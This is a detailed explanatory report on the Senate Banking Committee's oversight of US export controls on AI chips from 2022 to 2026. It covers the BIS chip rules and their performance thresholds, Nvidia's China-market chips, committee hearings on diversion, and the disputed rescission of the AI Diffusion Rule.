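# Senate Banking Committee oversight of US export controls on AI chips, 2022–2025

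## The committee, the export control agency and the chip rules

The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, usually known as the Senate Banking Committee, oversees US export controls. Since October 2022 those controls have covered the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It decides which chips need a license, which countries and buyers the requirement covers, and which applications to approve. The committee writes the statute under which BIS works, considers the president's nominees to run the agency, and questions officials about what they have done. It does not vote on the agency's rules or licensing decisions.

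BIS issued six main rules or packages of rules on AI chips between October 2022 and January 2025, all under President Biden. Most of the committee's powers over the agency in those years were for getting answers, and several required Democrats and Republicans to agree.

### Why a banking committee oversees chip exports

The *Standing Rules of the Senate* assign export controls to the Banking Committee. They do not list export controls among the Commerce Committee's subjects, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee has the corresponding role.

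The committee also played a large part in creating the statute that BIS now relies on, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gave BIS permanent authority. Before ECRA, BIS worked under a lapsed law, the Export Administration Act of 1979, which presidents kept in effect by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who then chaired the committee, called the old act "otherwise moribund" at a July 2019 hearing, printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020).

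In the later argument about chips, senators who want tighter controls and senators who want looser ones can both cite ECRA. The act directs BIS to control technologies essential to national security, but it also contains a preference for controls that allies share and a warning against controls that damage US companies' position in world markets. Eric Hirschhorn, who had run BIS under President Obama, told the committee at the same hearing that if the United States controls a technology alone and too tightly, research and eventually production are likely to move abroad.

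Two procedural provisions matter more for oversight than those general aims. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before it takes effect, and affected companies can challenge it in court under the same body of law. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from those requirements, so the agency can put a control into force the day it announces it. That leaves Congress as one of the few outside checks. The second provision requires the president to notify the Banking Committee and House Foreign Affairs in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain its purpose. It sets no minimum notice period and gives neither committee a veto.

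### Who led the committee

A senator from the majority party chairs the committee, and its senior minority-party member is the ranking member. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, was chair in the 117th Congress (2021–2022) and the 118th (2023–2024). Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, was ranking member when the first chip rule appeared in October 2022. He retired in January 2023, and Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, replaced him. Brown lost his seat in November 2024, when Republicans also won control of the Senate. When the 119th Congress began in January 2025, Scott became chair and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, became ranking member.

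### What the committee can compel

The committee adopted its internal rules in February 2021 and kept them throughout this period. Scott had them reprinted in the Congressional Record (2025) when he became chairman.

Hearings are the committee's most visible tool. In practice the chair chooses the subject and invites the witnesses, who can decline. At the 2019 hearing Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, complained that the administration had again sent nobody. To force a witness to attend, the chair needs either the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote of the committee. Opening an investigation requires authorization from the full Senate, the full committee, or the chair and ranking member together. A ranking member cannot do either alone. Each senator has only five minutes per round to question a witness, which is not much time to cover a regulation with dozens of pages of technical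 definitions.

Questions for the record partly make up for this. Any member, including those in the minority, can submit written questions up to seven days after a hearing, and the rules require witnesses to answer within 45 days of appearing. But the rules set no penalty for a late or empty answer.

The committee has more leverage over nominees. The Banking Committee handles nominations for the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security and the two assistant secretaries below, one for export administration (licensing and rules) and one for enforcement. All three need Senate confirmation. Nominees fill in a questionnaire and normally testify under oath at least five days after the committee receives it. The committee then waits at least 24 hours after receiving the hearing transcript before it votes, unless every member agrees to waive the delay. Sending a nomination to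 the full Senate takes a majority of the members present, so a united majority can approve a nominee over the minority's objections. The minority mostly gets sworn answers it can quote later.

BIS can ordinarily ignore a senator's letter, but a request for information from the chairman or ranking minority member of a committee of appropriate jurisdiction has statutory force. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires BIS to keep license applications, license decisions and investigation files from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release serves the national interest. Under subsection (h), however, any information obtained at any time under the export regulations "shall be made available" to the committee if either of those two members asks. The ranking minority member therefore has a right to BIS's licensing files without the chair's consent or a vote.

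The clause has several weaknesses. Members may not disclose what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest, so a ranking member may learn what BIS has licensed but be unable to publish it. The clause also sets no deadline and names no penalty. The phrase "information obtained" plainly covers company filings, but it is less clear that it covers the agency's own drafts. Warren invoked the clause to request both kinds of material in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asking for license records and chipmakers' quarterly reports as well as drafts of a BIS guidance document.

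Legislation is the committee's only tool for directly changing a rule. Bills on export controls go to the Banking Committee, where a majority of the members present can send one to the floor, and an amended ECRA would bind BIS. But a bill must also pass both houses and either be signed by the president or survive a veto. BIS can rewrite a rule in a few months, so a legislative response will usually come late, if at all.

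### The October 2022 rule and the A800

The first chip rule was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on October 7. Its chip controls took effect on October 21. The rule required a license to send certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. Most applications faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse them unless the applicant could justify an approval. The rule also covered many chips that foreign factories make with US technology, which matters because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. Other parts restricted chipmaking equipment and the help Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China.

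The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military modernization, weapons design and mass surveillance as its reasons for the chip rules. In a briefing three weeks later, BIS (2022) described a broader change of policy. The United States had previously tried to stay some distance ahead of its competitors in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, but would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

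The control covered a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing power and could also transfer data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The transfer rate mattered because training a large AI model takes many chips that must constantly exchange results.

BIS now calls the first measure total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

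MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on, and including it puts chips advertised for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on the same scale. In practice, one can multiply the trillions of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's datasheet by the bit length. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts.

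Nvidia rates its A100, a widely used AI chip released in 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That is 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both conditions, so it needed a license.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for the Chinese market with the same computing power but links a third slower, at 400 gigabytes per second. Its TPP was still 4,992, but the slower links meant it did not meet the second condition, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license.

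### The October 2023 rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS released the new rule on October 17, 2023, and it took effect on November 17. It dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under control, and the A800 was covered.

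Dropping that condition alone would still have let buyers get around the rule by buying a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only area made with modern, non-planar transistors. The A100 and A800 measure about 826 square millimeters, giving a density of 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. A chip half that size with half the TPP, 2,496, would have the same density.

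The rule used the two measures to sort data-center chips into two tiers:

- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. These need a license, with a presumption of denial for China.
- The lower tier covers chips below those limits that have either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A seller can notify BIS of a planned export to China, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a license.

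Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the lower tier's limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.91, under the limit of 3.2 for chips with its TPP. If Nvidia had put the same computing power on a chip of 740 square millimeters or less, the density would have reached 3.2 and the lower tier would have applied. Nvidia instead used the large die of the H100, its leading chip at the time, and disabled much of its capacity.

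| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | License needed | License needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | No license | License needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No license or notice |

The last row shows a side effect of the redesign. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100 had. The limits did not cover memory speed either, and the H20's memory was about twice as fast as the A100's. Memory speed matters a good deal for running a finished AI model, as opposed to training one. The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, the measure BIS had chosen, but that figure understates the H20's usefulness.

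The 2023 rule also dealt with diversion, the movement of controlled chips to forbidden buyers through intermediaries or third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. It extended the license requirement to many more countries, including all those under a US arms embargo. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the rule also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau.

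### The 2024 updates

The rule that took effect on April 4, 2024, mainly corrected and clarified the October 2023 package. It also split the notification procedure in two. According to a press release carried by Publicnow (2024), it kept one license exception for exports that require notice to BIS and added another for those that do not.

BIS issued a more substantial package on December 2, 2024. It placed controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. It also added 140 more entities to its list of restricted parties. BIS did not change the TPP or density limits, so the H20 remained legal to sell.

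### The two rules of January 2025

The last two rules came out in the week before Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide, then relaxed the requirement by destination. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, faced few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, were in a middle group with a cap on chip imports.

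Each middle-group country had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 combined, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count against the ceiling. Large cloud companies could also get standing approval to build data centers in middle-group countries without counting against the ceiling. These companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power in the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

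The rule also placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The control applied to unpublished weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, with an exception for most transfers to companies from the United States and the 18 partners. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

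BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule a day after the Diffusion Rule. It responded to a failure described in Warren's 2026 letter, in which the Chinese company Huawei used a shell intermediary to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC. The rule required foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that any advanced logic chip they made was a controlled AI chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the chip's designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

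The two rules depended on each other. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule specified which chips a foundry had to treat as controlled but, as the Senate Banking Committee letter argues, did not itself require a license for them. The AI Diffusion Rule required the license for shipments to intermediaries in countries such as Singapore or Malaysia.

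## Hearings under Sherrod Brown on the 2022 and 2023 controls

While Sherrod Brown was chair, the committee took up export controls at hearings in July 2022, February and May 2023, and January and July 2024. AI chips were a small part of most of these hearings, and senators spent more time on Russia, fentanyl, farmland and foreign investment. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to China at the time of the February 2023 hearing, and the H20 at the time of the July 2024 hearing. No senator at either hearing asked aloud about those chips or the performance limits they were designed to stay under.

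When senators did discuss chips, they mostly argued about whether the United States could control exports without its allies and whether BIS could enforce its existing rules.

### July 2022: cutoffs under review

Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, was the only witness at the July 14, 2022, hearing, twelve weeks before the first chip rule. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February dominated the agenda. The full title of the printed record, the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing national security and foreign policy through export controls* (2023), lists enforcement, human rights, BIS's work with allies and its response to Russia, but not chips.

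Senators from both parties discussed semiconductors, but mainly the shortage of them and a pending bill to fund American research and chipmaking, according to *SBC Hearing on Oversight of the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022), a summary by SIFMA, a securities industry trade group. In the short exchange that bore on the coming rule, Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, asked how BIS was keeping advanced technology away from the Chinese government. Estevez replied that BIS had cutoff points for the most advanced semiconductors and was completely reviewing those policies.

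Pat Toomey, then the ranking member, said in his *Opening Statement* (2022) that BIS could in effect reshape the supply chains of whole industries, so it should protect national security "without unduly harming America's economic interests". He asked Estevez whether BIS had enough authority to stop sensitive technology from reaching China, and Estevez said it did. Estevez told Brown and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, that he could use more technologists, more enforcement officers and a larger budget.

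Estevez also wanted BIS to be able to stop Americans from supporting China's intelligence and surveillance services, as it already could for the Chinese military. Brown later credited the committee, under his and Toomey's leadership, with expanding BIS's authority over exports to foreign militaries, intelligence services and security forces. BIS proposed rules under the new law on July 25, 2024, two years after Estevez's request.

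Senator Elizabeth Warren used her time to discuss gun exports. The Trump administration had moved the licensing of assault weapon exports from the State Department to Commerce. According to Warren's office (2022), Commerce had since approved $15.7 billion of these exports, 30 percent more than State had, and denied fewer than one application in 200.

### February 2023: one question about the chip rule

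The hearing on February 28, 2023, came four months after the first chip controls took effect. All three witnesses were former officials. Daleep Singh had helped design the Russia sanctions in the Biden White House, Clay Lowery had worked at the Treasury, and Kevin Wolf had run licensing at BIS from 2010 to 2017.

Fourteen senators asked questions at the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2024), and only Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked about the chip controls. The transcript is mostly about sanctions on Russia and the price cap on its oil. Four senators asked about foreign purchases of farmland or the screening of foreign investment. Warren asked about ransomware and the cryptocurrency that victims use to pay ransoms.

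Van Hollen had supported the Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei. He liked that the new controls covered a class of chips instead of a single company, and asked how well they were working. Wolf called them "extraordinarily effective" because BIS had simultaneously restricted exports from the United States, work by Americans, and foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. In his answer, he gave no figures and did not mention the A800.

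Wolf was less confident about enforcement. The goods were small, commercial and foreign-made, he said, and they changed hands outside the United States. Allied governments' enforcement agencies also lagged behind their licensing officials.

Wolf spent most of his testimony on allies. Governments set up today's international export control agreements in the 1990s to keep items for nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons from dangerous buyers. Many allies' laws still follow that purpose, so those governments may have no legal power to restrict a commercial chip because of a broader strategic rivalry with China. The agreements are also hard to change because each member has a veto, and Russia belongs to three of the four.

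Wolf therefore proposed a new group without Russia. It would take over the traditional work that Russia could block and also cover technologies that matter to competition with China and Russia. Members would have to change their laws and pay for enforcement. In return, the United States would lower export control barriers among close allies. Wolf expected this to be hard, partly because many allies suspected Washington wanted to help US companies at the expense of theirs.

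In written follow-up questions, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, cited reports that Japan and the Netherlands were close to joining the October 2022 controls, and asked Wolf and Singh what would happen if partners refused. Tim Scott, by then the ranking member, asked Wolf in writing whether export controls were effective or targeted enough to stop Russia and China from developing more advanced systems. When the committee printed the record in 2024, long after the 45-day deadline, it had received no answer to any of these questions.

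### May 2023 and January 2024

On May 31, 2023, the committee heard from two BIS assistant secretaries: Thea Kendler, who oversaw licensing and rules, and Matthew Axelrod, who oversaw enforcement. Two Treasury officials, Elizabeth Rosenberg and Paul Rosen, testified alongside them.

Kendler said that BIS had taken strong action against China's ability to use AI and supercomputers for its military, and that nearly 700 Chinese parties were on its Entity List of restricted parties. Axelrod described tougher penalties, partnerships with other agencies, and checks on what foreign buyers did with their purchases.

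Senators did not press the witnesses much on chips. SIFMA's *Countering China* (2023) describes long exchanges on investment in China, fentanyl, money laundering and cryptocurrency, but only one under the heading of advanced technology. In it, Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether BIS had drafted a rule to revoke the licenses that let companies keep selling to Huawei. Kendler said it had not, but was studying the matter. SIFMA is a securities trade group, so its summary may focus on financial questions and understate the attention to export controls. However, three of the four witnesses did cover subjects that were outside export controls or overlapped with the Treasury's work.

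In January 2024 the committee heard outside experts on enforcement data. Enforcement was also the sharpest dispute about chips when Kendler returned that July.

### July 2024: Brown's case and Scott's

The hearing on July 25, 2024, covered export controls, investment screening and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial production for national defense. Kendler testified with Rosen, Grant Harris of Commerce and Laura Taylor-Kale of the Defense Department. Of the nine senators who asked questions, three asked about chips or chipmaking machines. Warren asked about Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mines near military bases. Scott asked about guns. He said BIS had revoked export licenses worth more than $71 million to one South Carolina firm, the opposite of Warren's complaint in 2022.

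In their opening statements, Brown and Scott gave different reasons for having export controls. Brown started from the loss of factory jobs in Ohio. He said companies had moved production to China for cheaper labor and had taken their technology and trade secrets with them, which helped China build up its military. He had made a similar argument in February 2023, when he also said that China's policy of civil-military fusion erased the line between commercial and military technology. He wanted the government to restrict what China could buy while rebuilding industry at home. He also noted, without criticism, that BIS had expanded its semiconductor controls since the previous year's hearing.

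The argument about offshoring applies better to chipmaking equipment and know-how than to AI chips. A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip gets computing power but not the ability to make the chip, and blocking the sale of a chip made in Taiwan does not bring a factory back to Ohio. Brown's military argument does apply to chips. Kendler wrote in her statement, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), that export controls are usually meant to stop military uses and allow civilian ones. That is hard when the Chinese government can make a civilian buyer cooperate with the military.

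Scott wanted controls that were narrower and cost US companies less. In February 2023 he complained that Washington used its economic tools as "hammers instead of scalpels", though he was talking mainly about sanctions. In July 2024 he applied the same thinking to chips. He said a New York Federal Reserve study had found that the Biden administration's export controls caused $130 billion in financial losses across the semiconductor industry, along with lower profits and lost jobs.

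Scott did not say whether the $130 billion was lost sales or a fall in share prices. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican who cited a New York Fed report later in the hearing, listed lost revenue and lost stock market value as separate effects. A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect as well as what companies have already lost. Scott also did not name any chip or technical limit he would change. Kendler, too, claimed precision for BIS, describing its policy toward China as a "scalpel approach" in a written statement.

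### Whether controls by one country fail

Scott and Kendler agreed that controls work better when allies join them. Scott warned that China could otherwise buy the same technology and equipment "from our friends". Kendler said that if the United States alone imposed controls, "we may fail", and compared acting alone to damming half a river. In her written statement, she acknowledged that unilateral controls are sometimes necessary.

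The argument is strongest for chipmaking equipment, because ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan also sell advanced machines and a US control on its own could move sales to them. Kendler said the Dutch and Japanese governments now had controls comparable to those BIS had adopted in October 2023. Van Hollen had heard that progress was slower than expected. He asked when BIS would use the foreign direct product rule, which lets it require licenses for certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Kendler first talked about the importance of coordinating with allies. When he pointed out that he had asked specifically about the rule, she said BIS was using it more often, called it "a heavy measure" and offered to discuss with him when it might be appropriate.

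The argument is weaker for AI chips. The October 2022 rule already covered foreign-made chips such as Nvidia's, and nobody at the July 2024 hearing named an allied company that sold a substitute. Wolf had also judged the controls a success in February 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands had reportedly not yet finished negotiating their own. If he was right, unilateral US controls had a large effect, at least at first.

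A unilateral control could also fail over time. Kendler acknowledged that foreign manufacturers might design US components out of their products to escape US rules. In a written answer after the February 2023 hearing, Lowery had said that limits on American investment in China, if imposed without allies, would resemble a unilateral export control because Americans could lose access to markets with little or no effect on the threat.

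Britt said the controls might push Chinese companies to develop the technology themselves, and asked Kendler how BIS balanced that risk against national security. Kendler talked about targeting only the most advanced chips and working with allies. Targeting does limit the number of products that Chinese companies need to replace, but Kendler did not address the fact that controls by allies leave those companies with fewer foreign suppliers and more reason to build their own products.

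None of the witnesses offered a direct measure of how much computing power the controls had kept from China. Kendler's written statement did give licensing figures for 2023, covering all controlled goods and not just chips:

- BIS and its partner agencies reviewed about 4,494 applications for exports to China, and denied about 30 percent or returned them without action.
- A China application took 92 days on average, compared with 31 days for other countries and 76 days for China in 2021.
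- Applications for China fell by 10.7 percent from 2022.

These figures show that BIS was reviewing applications more slowly, but they do not measure whether the chip controls worked. As Kendler noted, companies often do not apply when they expect a refusal, so strict controls can lower the number of applications without raising the share refused. The figures also leave out smuggling, because smugglers do not apply for licenses.

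### Kennedy and the diversion of Nvidia chips

On July 8, 2024, Kennedy wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the diversion of AI chips to China. At the hearing 17 days later, he cited a Wall Street Journal investigation that he said had identified at least 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, some of them selling eight-chip servers for about $300,000 each. He also cited an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, with a median of 12,500 chips. At the price Kennedy quoted, servers holding that many chips would cost roughly $470 million.

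Kennedy first questioned Rosen, who oversees foreign investment and had to refer him to Kendler. Kennedy then asked her why the government was allowing the chips to reach China. She said that BIS controlled the most advanced chips and examined where they were going. When he brought up the distributors, she said she did not know the website he meant, although he was describing a newspaper investigation. He asked her several times whether she had known about the distributors before that day. She never answered yes or no, but said that BIS tracked illicit networks, that its enforcement staff would investigate such allegations, and that BIS would add companies like these to the Entity List.

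"But you haven't done it yet," Kennedy replied.

One reason Kendler struggled was that she ran licensing, while Axelrod, who ran enforcement, was not at the hearing. She may also have been unable to discuss open investigations, though she did not say so. But her assurance that BIS refused applications inconsistent with national security did not answer Kennedy's complaint about sellers who had not applied for licenses. It was also reasonable to expect a senior BIS official to know about a prominent report that chips were getting past the agency's main AI control, especially after a senator on its oversight committee had written to the Commerce secretary about diversion.

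Kennedy overstated one part of his case when he asked Kendler whether she was aware that 12,500 chips "have been sold", having introduced that figure as an estimate. The 70 distributors were stronger evidence that a market existed than the estimate was of the market's size.

Brown cut off the exchange, saying he shared Kennedy's concerns and that they were one reason BIS needed more money. Kennedy disagreed and said BIS needed people who talked to each other, used the internet and read the newspaper. Both senators had a point. BIS did not need a new computer system to find distributors that reporters had already found. But tracing a server through several intermediaries and proving who broke the law takes investigators and data, and BIS had only 150 enforcement agents for all the goods it controlled worldwide.

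### BIS's requests for money and authority

BIS officials had been asking the committee for more resources since Estevez's appearance in 2022. In May 2023, when Brown asked what investments the agency needed, Kendler endorsed the president's budget request for the following year. In July 2024, answering Cortez Masto, she said that if she could have one thing, it would be roughly $100 million to modernize BIS's information technology. That was more than half of the agency's annual budget, which was $191 million in both fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

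The agency's licensing system dated from 2006 and its enforcement system from 2008. Kendler wrote in a statement that new systems would help BIS combine government and commercial data, and trace goods through a supply chain after export. Kendler also wrote that license applications had "nearly doubled" in a decade, but the figures in the statement, just under 26,000 in 2013 and more than 42,000 in recent years, show a rise of about 60 percent. The increase was still large for an agency whose budget, by Kendler's account, had barely kept up with inflation.

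Kendler also asked for broader legal authority, though Estevez had said in 2022 that BIS did not need it. When Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, asked what Congress could add, she mentioned remote access to data centers and other advanced technology. Export controls can block chip shipments, but a Chinese company can still rent time on chips in another country over the internet. She also wanted authority to hire technical experts temporarily.

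Kendler acknowledged that the Banking Committee could not appropriate the $100 million itself, but asked for its support. She also told Cortez Masto that the old systems were one reason BIS had been slow to answer questions from Congress.

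## The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

President Trump took office five days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025. Senators therefore had about four months to persuade the new administration to keep, change or drop it.

On May 13 the administration dropped the rule by press release but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. That caused trouble because the rule had absorbed an older restriction on sales to Chinese companies abroad and supplied the license requirement on which the Foundry Due Diligence Rule relied. Much of Warren's later dispute with BIS was about whether those two controls still worked.

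### Senators and nominees before the rescission

On February 26, 2025, the day before Jeffrey Kessler's hearing as Trump's nominee to run BIS, Warren sent him a letter asking him to strengthen the rule during the review she expected the administration to conduct (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She wanted to keep the worldwide license requirement and a licensing policy that held the most advanced AI training capacity in the United States. She also thought the rule would give "swing states" a reason to align with Washington.

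Kessler repeated in writing what he had said at the hearing, that he had concerns about the rule, and said he would consider "more effective, less burdensome ways" to address the problem. Warren asked him to keep a requirement that US companies hold 50 percent of their computing infrastructure in the United States. He said he favored policies that encouraged companies to build at home, but he did not commit to keeping the requirement. Warren had described it too broadly, since it applied only to US companies with standing approval to build in middle-group countries.

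Warren put similar questions to Landon Heid, the nominee for assistant secretary for export administration, whose hearing was on April 10. Heid (2025), in *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid*, gave no opinion of the Diffusion Rule. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was seeking US AI technology through smuggling and "third-country carve outs", and that export controls had to address this. His answer is closer to an argument for a worldwide license requirement than for dropping one. He replied to the question about the 50 percent requirement only by saying that Trump was committed to robust computing capacity at home.

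The day after Heid's hearing, seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to withdraw the rule, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska led the letter. Of the signers, only he and Thom Tillis of North Carolina sat on the Banking Committee. The others were Ted Budd, Markwayne Mullin, Eric Schmitt, Tommy Tuberville and Roger Wicker. Scott, the committee's chairman, did not sign.

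In *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2025), the senators mainly argued that buyers in the middle group, faced with purchase limits and slow licensing, might turn to cheap Chinese chips or develop their own AI technology outside the reach of US export controls. They also thought that companies would struggle to comply with the rule and that the government would find it even harder to enforce. They objected to Israel's place in the middle group, but not to the restrictions on China, and wanted Lutnick to propose an alternative before May 15.

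They overstated the rule's restrictions when they wrote that only 18 countries would have access to American technology. Countries in the middle group could still import chips, subject to limits.

The warning about Chinese substitutes depends on how many chips China could spare. In June 2026, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave the committee figures that weaken that warning, at least for the near term. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that put Huawei's likely output for 2026 at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and US production at about 6.89 million. Chinese AI companies were also complaining of shortages at home. The senators' other worry, that countries would develop their own technology, is harder to test because it would take years to happen.

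### A press release instead of a repeal

In a May 7 statement, Ricketts welcomed the planned rescission and said he looked forward to working with the administration on a new rule (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025). BIS announced the rescission on May 13, two days before the compliance date. Kessler, who by then ran the agency, told his staff not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). BIS said it would formalize the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later.

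None of this changed the regulations. Commerce described its own action inconsistently, saying in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

In November 2025, Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. These requirements are separate from the public comment procedures that ECRA lets BIS skip.

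Commerce argued that the press release was only the first step toward a new rule and merely told the public how the agency would use its enforcement discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, GAO accepted only the first argument. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule.

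GAO reached the opposite conclusion about the decision not to enforce. Kessler's instruction was definite, applied to every company the rule covered, and was not part of any process that might revise it. GAO contrasted it with a 2024 case in which the Education Department temporarily spared student borrowers the usual penalties for missed payments, but they still owed the money and interest still accrued. Commerce, by contrast, suspended licensing and reporting obligations across the board. It had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which weakened its claim that the policy was a matter of internal procedure.

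GAO concluded that Commerce should have sent the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it took effect, and that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force a year after BIS announced its end. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record on May 18, 2026. But GAO could not make BIS enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge the risk for themselves. A company that shipped without a license was relying on a promise not to enforce the rule.

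### The Warren–Rounds letter

While the promised replacement was pending, Warren found a Republican ally on the committee in Mike Rounds of South Dakota. On July 31, 2025, they wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They granted that critics had been right to call the Diffusion Rule "overly complicated and burdensome", and asked the administration to keep two things from it:

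- incentives for companies to keep most of the computing infrastructure they use to train frontier models in the United States
- strong security requirements for data centers abroad

The senators asked for much less than Warren had asked of Kessler in February. They did not ask for the worldwide license requirement or the country ceilings, and their request on domestic computing was narrower than the old 50 percent requirement because it covered only training. Kessler had already told Warren that he supported incentives to build computing infrastructure in the United States, so he accepted that request in principle.

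Warren and Rounds argued that foreign subsidies were drawing AI data centers overseas, and that the United States could lose jobs and its lead in military AI as a result. They compared this with chipmaking, saying the US share of world production had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent.

The comparison works better for jobs than for technology. A country gains experience in making chips from a chip factory, but not from hosting a data center full of Nvidia chips. Hosting does give it physical control over the machines and whatever AI models run on them. Security requirements could reduce the risk of theft but would not stop a host government from seizing a data center. The risk of seizure is a stronger reason for keeping the most important data centers at home.

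### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

The Diffusion Rule had incorporated an older restriction, in force since November 2023, that required a license for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The requirement applied to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia as well as to the parent.

The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful tier of chips, from a section about restricted buyers into its new worldwide license requirement. The move made little difference while BIS intended to enforce the rule, because the subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a license, as did most other buyers. Once BIS said it would not enforce the rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied. The doubt was limited to the most powerful chips, because the requirement for weaker chips had not been moved.

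BIS addressed the question more than a year later, on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. The non-enforcement policy applied only to chips for buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS added that bona fide data center operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

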